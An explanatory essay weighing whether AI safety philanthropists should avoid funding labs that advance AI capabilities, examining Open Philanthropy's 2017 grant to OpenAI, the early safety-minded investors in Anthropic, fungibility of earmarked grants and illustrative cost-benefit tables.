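# Whether AI safety donors should avoid funding organizations that advance AI capabilities

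## Why could a grant to an AI lab with a safety team do harm?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Philanthropists pay for much of it. The best-known grantmaker is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025). Smaller donors also contribute, and there may soon be more of them. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a lot of new money could appear as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic become able to sell their shares.

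AI safety donors worry that a recipient's ordinary work may make the problem worse, a worry that donors to a malaria charity mostly don't have. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. They employ safety researchers, but their main business is capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Some donors therefore follow a rule of not giving to organizations that advance capabilities, even ones with a good safety team. They want to avoid a net-negative grant, one that leaves the world worse off than making no grant. Arguments about the rule mostly concern Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and the early investments in Anthropic by safety-minded backers.

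The rule is stricter than thezvi's general warning to donors not to fund anyone whose actions they themselves think are harmful. A donor could heed that warning and still fund a lab after deciding that its safety work outweighs the rest of its work. Donors who follow the rule think that this judgement is wrong too often, or that the harm is too large when it is wrong.

### The premise: less time

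The rule is based on the claim that faster capabilities research leaves less time for safety research. Nobody knows how to make sure that an AI system far more capable than people would do what people want. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and they have until such a system exists to solve it. The people doing capabilities research largely decide when that will be. If they build it a year sooner and safety research doesn't speed up, safety researchers have one year less to solve the problem.

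The value of an extra year depends on what a donor expects to happen by default. *lukeprog's Quick takes* compares three views. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Mowshowitz believes that everyone probably dies if anyone builds it in conditions like today's. A milder view, common among effective altruists (who try to give where their money does the most good), is that the outcome is hard to predict, but the chance of disaster is worryingly high and the world isn't ready. On Yudkowsky's view, extra time helps only if somebody uses it to stop superintelligence from being built. On the other two, it also helps if researchers or governments use it to improve the odds.

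*Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) favors funding advocacy for regulation that would pause or slow AI development, citing a disturbingly high probability that alignment research won't have succeeded by the time superintelligent AI arrives. A donor who gives for this reason is trying to gain time, and a grant that speeds up a lab would undo some of what their other grants paid for.

The harm from speeding up AI development depends on which years of safety research are lost. Safety researchers learn a lot by experimenting on capable systems, so they would probably get more out of a year with very strong models than a year before such models existed. If a grant makes the first very capable models and the first dangerous ones arrive earlier by the same amount, researchers lose some early, less productive time, but if it shortens the period between the two, they lose the time they need most.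 It is hard to predict which effect a given grant would have.

Faster AI progress could also do good. If AI can cure diseases, delaying it by a year means more people die of them. The usual reply is that delay only postpones AI's benefits, while a catastrophe would eliminate them. The strength of this reply depends on whose future one counts, so people who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether to speed up AI. Suppose getting AI a year sooner is worth one year of its benefits. Someone who values humanity's whole future at a thousand such years should reject the speed-up if it adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of losing everything. For someone who counts only people now alive, and values their future at forty such years, the limit is 2.5 percentage points.

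Other critics accept the danger but argue that donors should help a careful lab take the lead if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway. A careful lab in the lead might slow down when it saw signs of danger, share its safety methods with rivals and tell governments what was coming. A lab far behind the frontier would find most of that hard to do.

I doubt anyone can dismiss this argument outright, but it needs several things to be true at once. The lead has to be long enough to be useful, and the lab has to spend it on safety when its investors, staff and the rivals just behind it all give it reasons not to. The donor has to predict this years ahead from what the founders say about themselves. The argument is also in tension with another common defence of such grants, that the sum is too small to affect the pace of AI. A grant too small to speed the lab up is also too small to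 put it in the lead. Anyone who justifies the grant by the lead has to accept that the grant advances capabilities and argue that this lab should have them first.

### How a grant speeds things up

The most direct way a grant could do harm is by funding capabilities research. A lab with more money for computing power and salaries usually gets further in a year. The harm depends on the grant's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If another funder would have given the same amount a month later, the lab has only received the money a month sooner. Replaceability, the degree to which other funders would have supplied the money, is high for a lab with many willing investors and lower for an unproven one. The same $10 million can therefore matter a great deal in a lab's first year and hardly at all in its tenth.

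The argument that another funder would have supported the lab anyway is a weaker excuse than it first appears. That funder still has the money and, if it wants to profit from AI, may invest some of it in a rival lab. The excuse is also a problem when many donors use it. If ten donors each give because the other nine would have given anyway, the lab collects from all ten, and each can truthfully claim to have made little difference. thezvi advises donors to charities not to think purely on the margin, since a donor who will only ever be the funder of last resort rewards charities for putting their best work at risk. That advice concerns worthy recipients, but donors to AI labs who reason alike are also in effect setting a policy, and they should consider its consequences.

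A grant can also help a lab to recruit. People who would never join a company they thought reckless may join one that safety-minded philanthropists support. Once there, they may move from safety work to capabilities work, or do safety work that makes the product better. Programmes that train new safety researchers run a similar risk, even if they give labs no money. thezvi lists "feeding capability researchers to AI labs" among the worries about them, and would direct further money to programmes that take care not to become a hiring channel. This worry is secondary in that guide to the complaint that so many good organizations already lack funds that training more people for them seems less urgent. Placing people dedicated to safety inside a lab may also do good, so a donor would want to know what a programme's graduates work on after a few years, and not only how many of them labs have hired.

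A grant from a donor known for worrying about AI also serves as an endorsement. It suggests that someone who looked hard at the company found it acceptable, which can reassure investors, journalists and officials who won't read the grant agreement to see what it paid for. It is also awkward for the donor to criticize a company in public after backing it. Nobody knows how much any of this speeds up AI, but it probably matters more for a new lab than for one whose products are already well known.

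Finally, a grant to one lab can speed up its competitors. When one lab gets ahead, the others have reason to raise more money, release sooner and test less, and they can copy whatever the leader has shown to be possible. The total speed-up can then be larger than what the recipient achieved with the grant, or close to nothing if the rivals were already going as fast as they could. This argument is therefore strongest early on, when one more serious entrant changes what the others think they need to do.

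### Why earmarking may not help

Even a grant restricted to safety research can increase a lab's spending on capabilities. Unlike general support, which the lab may spend on anything it does, the grant must go to safety, but the lab can shift its other money, a problem known as fungibility. Suppose a lab plans to spend $8 million of its own money on safety, and a donor then gives it $10 million for safety research. The lab can spend the whole grant on safety, report this truthfully, and move its own $8 million to training bigger models. Safety spending then rises by $2 million and capabilities spending by $8 million.

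If the lab had no plans to pay for the project itself, the grant frees up no money for other work. A donor can also require the lab to maintain its own safety budget, but the lab must be willing to share its accounts, and nobody can observe what it would have spent without the grant. Even if conditions on spending ensure that every dollar goes where the donor intended, the grant may still improve the lab's reputation, spur its rivals and help it recruit.

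The safety research itself can also do harm. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is good for safety, but it also gives the lab a better product to sell. A gain in capabilities that results from safety work is called a capabilities spillover.

### A discount on the grant's value

The premise supports differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities, so a donor need not rule out every grant that contributes to capabilities. Safety research that also makes AI more capable is worth less than the same research without that effect, but it can still be worth funding. Capabilities research that draws other researchers towards kinds of AI that are easier to make safe is worth more than its direct results suggest, and in principle a donor might fund some of it.

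Safety work that companies would do anyway is a less valuable use of a grant for the same reason. A maker of self-driving cars already has strong reasons to prevent crashes, so a donor who pays for that research mostly saves the company money. Researchers working on the safety of today's models can find out quickly whether an idea works, but others are more likely to do this work without a grant. Theoretical work on superintelligence depends more on philanthropy, though donors have to take more of it on trust.

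The rule is compatible with labs having safety teams. Good safety research inside companies is welcome on the whole, since its researchers have access to the models that matter most. But a company that can pay for its own safety team doesn't need donations to do so, and the same money may achieve more if it goes to independent researchers.

### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a donor gives a lab $10 million for general support and gets some influence over it in return, such as a seat on the board. The influence does 5 units of good. Assume that any part of the grant that other funders would have supplied anyway does no harm, and that the rest all goes to capabilities research, where each $1 million does 2 units of harm.

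| Share other funders would have supplied | Extra money for capabilities research | Harm | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $2 million | 4 | +1 |
| 75% | $2.5 million | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | $5 million | 10 | −5 |

If *r* is the share that others would have supplied, the net value is 5 − 20(1 − *r*), which is zero when *r* is 75%. Earmarking lowers this break-even point if it holds. If only half of the extra money reaches capabilities research, the break-even point is 50%, and if no more than a quarter does, the net value can't be negative on these figures. A grant with a net value of +1 is better than leaving the money in the bank, but it may still be a poor choice, because $10 million for safety research elsewhere might have done far more good.

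The inputs are also related. High replaceability makes the harm smaller, but it tends to make the donor's influence smaller too, because a lab that could easily raise 80% of the money elsewhere has little reason to give this donor a board seat or to listen to whoever sits in it. If the influence were worth 3 units instead of 5, the grant in the top row would come out at −1.

Of these inputs, a real donor has the best chance of estimating replaceability, using the lab's past fundraising, its current offers and the terms other investors accept. But this evidence gives a range, perhaps 60% to 90%, and in the example that range runs from a clear loss to a clear gain. If the lab shares its budgets, the donor can also roughly estimate what fraction of the money reaches capabilities research. To estimate influence, the donor can list the formal powers that come with the grant but can only guess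 whether anyone will use them when it matters.

The harm per extra million dollars of capabilities spending is the hardest figure to estimate, because no record exists from which to calculate it and the donor won't be able to measure it afterwards. It helps a little that the units cancel, so the donor doesn't need to define a unit of good. They only have to judge how much extra capabilities spending they would accept in exchange for this influence, which in the example is $2.5 million. Two donors with the same evidence could easily differ on that amount by a factor of ten.

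## What did the 2017 grant to OpenAI achieve, and did it speed up AI?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million (Open Philanthropy 2017). OpenAI was then a nonprofit lab little more than a year old that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. The money was general support, not earmarked for safety. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work.

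### What Open Philanthropy wanted from the grant

Open Philanthropy expected general support to be "likely beneficial on its own", but its case for the grant depended on the partnership. It reasoned that very few companies were trying to build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world on a large scale), and that OpenAI and DeepMind mattered most. It thought a funder close to one of them could press for safety research there, make such research more respectable elsewhere, and get to know leading researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

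OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing general support and the partnership, so a narrower grant was at least under discussion. OpenAI might have offset an earmarked grant by moving its other money, but Open Philanthropy could have better defended itself against the charge of paying for capabilities research.

Open Philanthropy knew the size of the grant would surprise people. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, and it thought that if transformative AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead in this field, so it preferred being able to react to events to betting on one line of research. It was comfortable with the share of OpenAI's budget it would supply because OpenAI had other large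 sources of money.

The page ended by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this, but the ties also bear on its judgment that OpenAI was one of the two leading labs. For that judgment it had relied largely on its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI.

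### What the board seat led to

Open Philanthropy planned to check whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, whether the two organizations still agreed about risk, and whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. After three years, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI was a positive force for safety or was becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help.

Open Philanthropy was right to expect that OpenAI would be important. OpenAI is still one of the leading labs, and few people would have called that certain in 2017.

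The partnership's effects are much harder to establish. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded the grant, wrote in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz wasn't sure what he could legally share, and he noted that it is generally hard to show what difference one board member made. Board minutes might show what Karnofsky argued for and how he voted, but not what the other members would have done without him.

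OpenAI's staff produced influential safety research in those years, notably on training models from human feedback, which also made the models better products. But Amodei and Christiano, who led much of that work, were at OpenAI before Karnofsky joined the board, so little of it can be credited to the grant.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded a rival lab, Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Open Philanthropy's published terms gave the seat to Karnofsky by name and included no right to pick a successor. The grant may have led to Toner's appointment, but there is little public evidence for that.

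The connection became important in November 2023, when Toner and three other board members removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* quotes Toner as saying the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days. Toner left the board, as did Tasha McCauley, who also had ties to effective altruism.

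Critics of the grant take this as proof that it bought very little. Its defenders reply that the outcome was uncertain at the time, and that the same critics would probably have called the board seat a success if Altman had not returned. Some defenders think the mistake was losing the seats, not paying for one. The defenders are right that a bad outcome doesn't make the 2017 decision foolish. But Open Philanthropy was paying for influence that would matter in a crisis. When the crisis came, the staff's loyalty to Altman and the money behind him outweighed the board's legal authority over him. A donor could have foreseen some of that, because a lab's staff and investors usually want it to grow.

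The board's authority came from OpenAI's unusual structure, which has since changed twice. In March 2019, with Karnofsky on the board, OpenAI announced a for-profit company that would limit investors' returns and remain under the nonprofit's control, according to a timeline from OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a second restructuring in October 2025. It gave the nonprofit a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and direct power over safety decisions through a safety and security committee, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. The attorneys general kept the right to regular meetings and to 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight. That is more outside supervision than most AI companies have. However, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026 that all but one of the nonprofit's board members also sit on the company's board, so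 the nonprofit is supposed to restrain a company run by nearly the same people.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued over OpenAI's change from a charity to a business. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only with a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). One of OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had put no restrictions on his donations, and the jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict doesn't settle whether the change was good for safety. Open Philanthropy's grant was also general support, and after Karnofsky left the board, the grant's published terms gave Open Philanthropy no obvious way to hold OpenAI to any commitments.

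OpenAI's treatment of its own safety researchers also seems at odds with the hopes behind the 2017 grant. In July 2023, it promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. One defender of the grant thought this promise alone showed that the grant had been worthwhile. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because labs' computing power grows so fast. If OpenAI's doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 total would be just over 1% of its 2027 total. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. That month, it also emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it.

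Open Philanthropy set itself the question of whether its involvement would make OpenAI a positive force for safety. The public evidence that it did is weak, though OpenAI might have done worse without people like Karnofsky and Toner near the top.

### Would OpenAI have raised the money anyway?

Even if the grant brought little influence, it might have been harmless if OpenAI would have got the money from somebody else. After looking back at some communications from around 2016 and talking with Karnofsky, Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run down its money sooner, then held its 2019 fundraising round and created the for-profit company earlier, or that the other early funders might have given more. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI down and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped anything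 up.

The critics Moskovitz was answering thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have had less money or accepted worse terms from investors, and so progressed more slowly. Most didn't claim that it would never have existed. One asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had cheaper ways to raise money. Moskovitz replied that start-ups routinely give seats to major early backers, and that Altman's attitude had been more like a friendly invitation than a plea for funds.

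Moskovitz also pointed out that OpenAI's original funders had pledged up to $1 billion, which it could in theory have drawn on. Evidence from the Musk trial makes this a weak argument. Musk testified that he gave about $38 million in donations and rent, far less than he first pledged, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman told the court that Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million when he didn't get control of the planned for-profit company, The Mendocino Voice reported. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, and *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) lists Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, among the major donors. Altman described running the organization "on a shoestring". He had a motive to stress how poor OpenAI was, since his defence was that charity couldn't pay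 for its work, but the fundraising totals also suggest it was short of money.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a bit over a fifth of everything the OpenAI nonprofit raised. By OpenAI's own count, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from all its other donors. It spent roughly $30 million in 2017, about a quarter of it on cloud computing, so at that rate each $10 million payment covered around four months. The payments came in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to TechStory. If OpenAI had not received the first two and nobody had replaced them, it would have run out of money perhaps eight months sooner, or less than that once its spending grew.

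So Moskovitz's account is plausible, and in it the next fundraising round moves forward by some months. The dispute is over what OpenAI would have had to offer investors at that point. One commenter argued that research at the frontier is partly luck, like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to bring in serious investment. These odds are invented, but with them one can see why the size of OpenAI's other funding matters so much:

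| OpenAI's money from other donors | Chance of at least one success without the grant | With the extra $30 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $105 million (roughly what it raised) | 65% | 74% |
| $1 billion (what the founders announced) | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With the full $1 billion the grant makes no difference, and with what OpenAI really raised it adds nine percentage points.

Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, where investors had paid for a good story and small milestones. He argued that OpenAI wouldn't have needed a breakthrough worth $1 billion to survive, only enough progress for someone to invest $30 million at some valuation. He is probably right about survival, given how well known OpenAI's founders were. But a company that has to raise money early will often get less of it, on worse terms, and may drop some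 experiments while it looks. The urn argument holds even if OpenAI would have survived, as long as it would have tried fewer things.

Nobody knows which effect was larger. Without the grant, OpenAI might have become a for-profit company earlier, raised Microsoft's money sooner and advanced AI faster, in which case the grant slowed AI down, as Moskovitz hopes. Or OpenAI might have had less money and reached its important results later, in which case the grant sped AI up. Accounts and fundraising records can show how much money OpenAI had and when, but not what investors would have decided in 2018 about an offer OpenAI never made. Moskovitz is also an interested party, though he has seen correspondence that his critics haven't.

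Even a delay of several months at OpenAI would have delayed the whole field by less, because DeepMind and others were working on similar things. But the difference may be smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed its competitors into a race that might have started later if ChatGPT had been released later.

### What the endorsement was worth

Some objections to the grant would hold even if the money had changed nothing. The $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced, which supporters of the deal took as a sign that the board seat was cheap. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) argued that the seat was expensive, because if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was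 larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so anyone looking to Open Philanthropy for guidance would conclude that OpenAI was the best place for safety money.

Readers objected that OpenAI had famous founders and was already hiring the people it wanted, so it hardly needed an endorsement. They also offered more innocent explanations. OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat so that it could turn other organizations away. Or the $1 billion might have been mostly pledges, which would have made $30 million in cash valuable. Hoffman replied that this last possibility only changed his objection. Either the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, which was then selling the seat for an endorsement, or it was large enough to matter, and Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organization that Hoffman believed made the danger worse.

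The trial evidence suggests that the money mattered, which undermines the argument in Hoffman's title but leaves Open Philanthropy with the other half of the dilemma, that its grant may have helped OpenAI grow. Open Philanthropy could answer that influence over a lab is worth some growth in the lab, but that depends on how much influence it got.

Later critics said the grant enabled safety-washing, because OpenAI could point to a well-known safety funder on its board and look more responsible than it was. This is plausible, but it is hard to name an investor or official who changed course because of it. Critics also said the partnership made OpenAI a respectable employer for people worried about AI, and some of them went to work there, including on capabilities.

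Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended the grant in a comment on *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023). He called it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, because the board seat was cheap and the influence had done good, such as increasing the emphasis on alignment at OpenAI. He took the recruitment effect more seriously than many critics do, guessing that people with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, far more than $30 million could have. But he thought that most of them were not there because of the grant, and that their presence was probably good on balance because of their safety work and the influence they gained.

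Given those guesses, the endorsement matters most to the case. If the grant accounted for 1% of the speed-up that Greenblatt attributes to these employees, it brought advanced AI forward by between two and eleven days. That might be acceptable if the grant made OpenAI take alignment noticeably more seriously. If it accounted for 10%, the speed-up was between three weeks and nearly four months, and the grant's influence on OpenAI would have to be much better than anything the public can see to justify it. A survey of early employees who cared about AI risk could narrow this down by asking when they joined and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement affected their decision. The answers would depend on their memories, but they would be better evidence than either side has now.

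Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, all else being equal. But he thought OpenAI had done good things and set useful precedents, and that it cared more about the risks than its likely replacement would have. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record. Much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions, which he thought had been worthwhile, though he didn't name a decision that had gone differently as a result.

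By 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI in which he had a large financial interest through his wife's stake. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he was less positive than before about unusual governance structures for AI companies. They had appealed to him partly because so few other options seemed solid, and because he expected good governance to be hard to undo. He still considered them worth trying as experiments, but thought they could go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash.

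## Did safety-minded investors do good or harm by backing Anthropic?

Anthropic's early backers bought shares, so they were investing rather than donating. An investor who does well can give the profits to AI safety, possibly many times the original sum. But owning shares also gives the investor a financial reason to want the company to grow and to think well of it. Open Philanthropy had no shares in OpenAI, where it received a board seat in return for its grant.

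An investor who is easy to replace also has a better case than a donor who is easy to replace. A grant that others would have made anyway changes little. If others would have bought the same shares, the company ends up no bigger, but the profits go to someone who will spend them on safety instead of to a venture capital firm.

### The early rounds

In 2021, Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, which Jaan Tallinn led and Dustin Moskovitz joined. According to critics of the investment, Holden Karnofsky, the husband of one of Anthropic's founders, advised Moskovitz on it. The company promised "more reliable, general AI systems" in the title of its announcement (listed in Gwern.net's *'Anthropic' directory*), so investors could see that they were paying for capabilities as well as safety.

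About a year later, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange then run by Sam Bankman-Fried, put $500 million into a $580 million round in exchange for non-voting shares. This was by far the largest of the early investments. FTX collapsed that November, and its bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went to FTX's creditors. Bankman-Fried had been a large donor to AI safety, but the bankruptcy meant he could not donate the proceeds, a risk for anyone who plans to invest now and give later.

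*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's IPO filing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. The first round made up less than 0.1% of that total, though early money matters more than later money.

### The case for a safety lab at the frontier

Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers need models close to the most capable ones, because some dangers appear only in such models. Researchers can't learn to supervise a model that outwits its supervisors if they study only models too weak to do so. In 2022 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that Anthropic should therefore build models near the state of the art, but that it shouldn't race ahead, build bigger models than other labs or stoke excitement about giant models.

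But a lab that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep building larger systems, which cost more each year, and to pay for them it needs products that compete with everyone else's. Safety researchers also may not need a lab of their own. Outsiders can study frontier models if the companies let them in, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as accepting evaluators who work inside the company. Labs gave outsiders much less access in 2021, so the founders' argument was probably stronger then.

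Anthropic is now one of the companies that set the pace of AI development. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). In April it delayed the public release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Supporters can point to the delay as the kind of care they hoped for. Critics can answer that a company trying not to race ahead wouldn't have been the first to face that decision.

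Anthropic also used to promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. It dropped the promise in early 2026, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said the company had hoped such commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which hadn't happened. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said the commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. That pressure is a real problem, though having somebody else do the assessments would also remove it.

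Anthropic has since said that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This position is defensible for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful, but if every lab takes it, none of them slows down. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Such a plan would be far less restrained than the approach Amodei described in 2022.

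The founding argument has held up better on the research itself. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists AI safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among the work the company does in-house because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. This gives Anthropic a business reason to keep paying for the research, but it also means the company would probably do much of it without safety-minded investors.

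Benton (2026) describes his move from Anthropic to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that luck partly explains why Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's worst.

Early investors can't do much about any of this now. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so the other shareholders can't outvote it. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance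 than one for AI safety.

### Tallinn's defence

Tallinn told his critics in an online exchange that his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had in practice done something similar. He gave three reasons for his policy.

His first point was that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start without him, perhaps at a better price for the founders, as they funded several other companies started by former OpenAI staff. In his view, the Amodeis and their colleagues didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. One of his critics came to accept that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars without him.

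This argument is stronger than Moskovitz's similar one about OpenAI, because Anthropic was selling shares, while OpenAI in 2017 was asking for donations. But if the founders preferred Tallinn for his values, venture capital was not a perfect substitute for his money. The early investors may also have given Anthropic time to do research before it had to sell products. Anyone who defends them on that ground can't also argue that they made no difference.

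The second reason was that Tallinn gives more when he is richer. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and those figures exclude about half of his giving. He said his giving was limited partly by cryptocurrency prices and partly by the difficulty of selling his shares in private companies. So the grants made so far are weak evidence about what the Anthropic investment will pay for.

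Finally, Tallinn said the world needs his philanthropy more if AI advances faster, which is also when AI shares are worth most. If AI stalls, he has less to give, but safety work is also less urgent. Effective altruists call this mission hedging. It could fail if a sudden advance came before he could sell his shares, and Tallinn conceded that his policy "does not work too well" if very advanced AI is close.

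### Approval, imitation and silence

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency and decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. Mainly, he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans and its views on safety, or to take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

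Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a serious concern. It had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is similarly pessimistic about AI. He thought it plausible that Anthropic had used its safety-minded investors to attract its first staff, though he wasn't sure. If the investors did harm, they may have done most of it by helping Anthropic recruit. A venture capital firm could have replaced their money, but its backing wouldn't have reassured a researcher who was afraid of AI.

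Like-minded investors can each make the mistake of investing because the others would have invested anyway, just as donors can when they give. Tallinn called this criticism fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory, which says a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way.

Dai, whose refusal had prompted the remark, didn't accept this defence of it. He is unsure how to apply such theories to people, and suspects that one person's choice is linked to very few others in the way the theory requires. People differ in risk tolerance, ethics and trust in a company's founders, so they rarely reason the same way. Tallinn replied that he had used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts.

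The objection does not depend on the theory. Few wealthy people were worried about AI in 2021, and they could have talked to each other. One critic argued that they should have agreed not to help another company start building advanced AI. He admitted that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost the investors their influence and profits. The effect of a boycott again depends on whether venture capitalists were ready to invest instead. If they were, Anthropic would probably still have existed, but with different owners and perhaps different people wanting to work there.

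The same critic thought that an investment makes it socially harder to speak out later. Tallinn's record is mildly reassuring. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and his fund has supported groups that try to restrict AI development. But criticizing the industry is easier than criticizing a company you partly own, and nobody knows what he would have said about Anthropic without the shares. The critic suggested that investors publish their worries about a company before they buy into it, so that staff and customers know what to watch for and the investor finds those worries harder to forget. Tallinn answered only that such worries almost never come up with start-ups outside AI.

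Asked whether the safety work his money supported had made up for the extra competition, he said his fund's debates often return to uncertainty about whether an effect is good or bad on balance. It isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest, but he concedes that the difference may not have shown yet.

### What the profits may pay for

The case for investing now rests heavily on money that nobody has given away yet. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 18, 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. At that price, the commitments that she describes come to roughly $250 billion:

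| Source | Approximate value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Mostly late 2027; not binding |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company's match of staff pledges | $46 billion | Not before the staff's own shares |

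Most of this money isn't for AI safety. The founders have named no recipients, and Sataua notes that when Dario Amodei explained the pledge in January, he stressed the danger of extreme concentrations of wealth. The company says its fund might support traditional nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, and gives job losses as an example. Staff may prefer global health or animal welfare, two of the causes Pollard (2026) mentions in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Of the smaller gifts Canelakes lists, the clearest example of safety spending is $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. Anthropic has committed ten times as much to Bay Area charities, labour market research and a fellowship that places workers in nonprofits.

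According to a rough public estimate made before Anthropic's stock market debut, about 7% of the company's equity would end up paying for useful AI safety work. That would be $105 billion at the debut price. Safety-minded investors account for about a third of it, or $35 billion. By the same estimate, philanthropists will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026. Even if the $35 billion figure is ten times too high, the investors' share would cover more than two years of giving at that rate.

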